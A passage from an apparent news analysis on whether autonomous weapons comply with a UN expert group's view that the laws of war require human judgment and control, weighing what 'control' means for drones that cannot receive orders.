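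A United Nations expert group has taken a stricter position, concluding that compliance with the laws of war requires human judgment and control, according to Tom's Hardware. States will review its recommendations in Geneva in November. Adding "control" could matter a great deal for a weapon out of contact. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, but can control a drone that can't receive orders only if limits on area, time and target count as control. The Swedish munition might comply under that definition. But if control means being able to stop the weapon, even a Ukrainian drone in its last 20 seconds on target lock would not comply.
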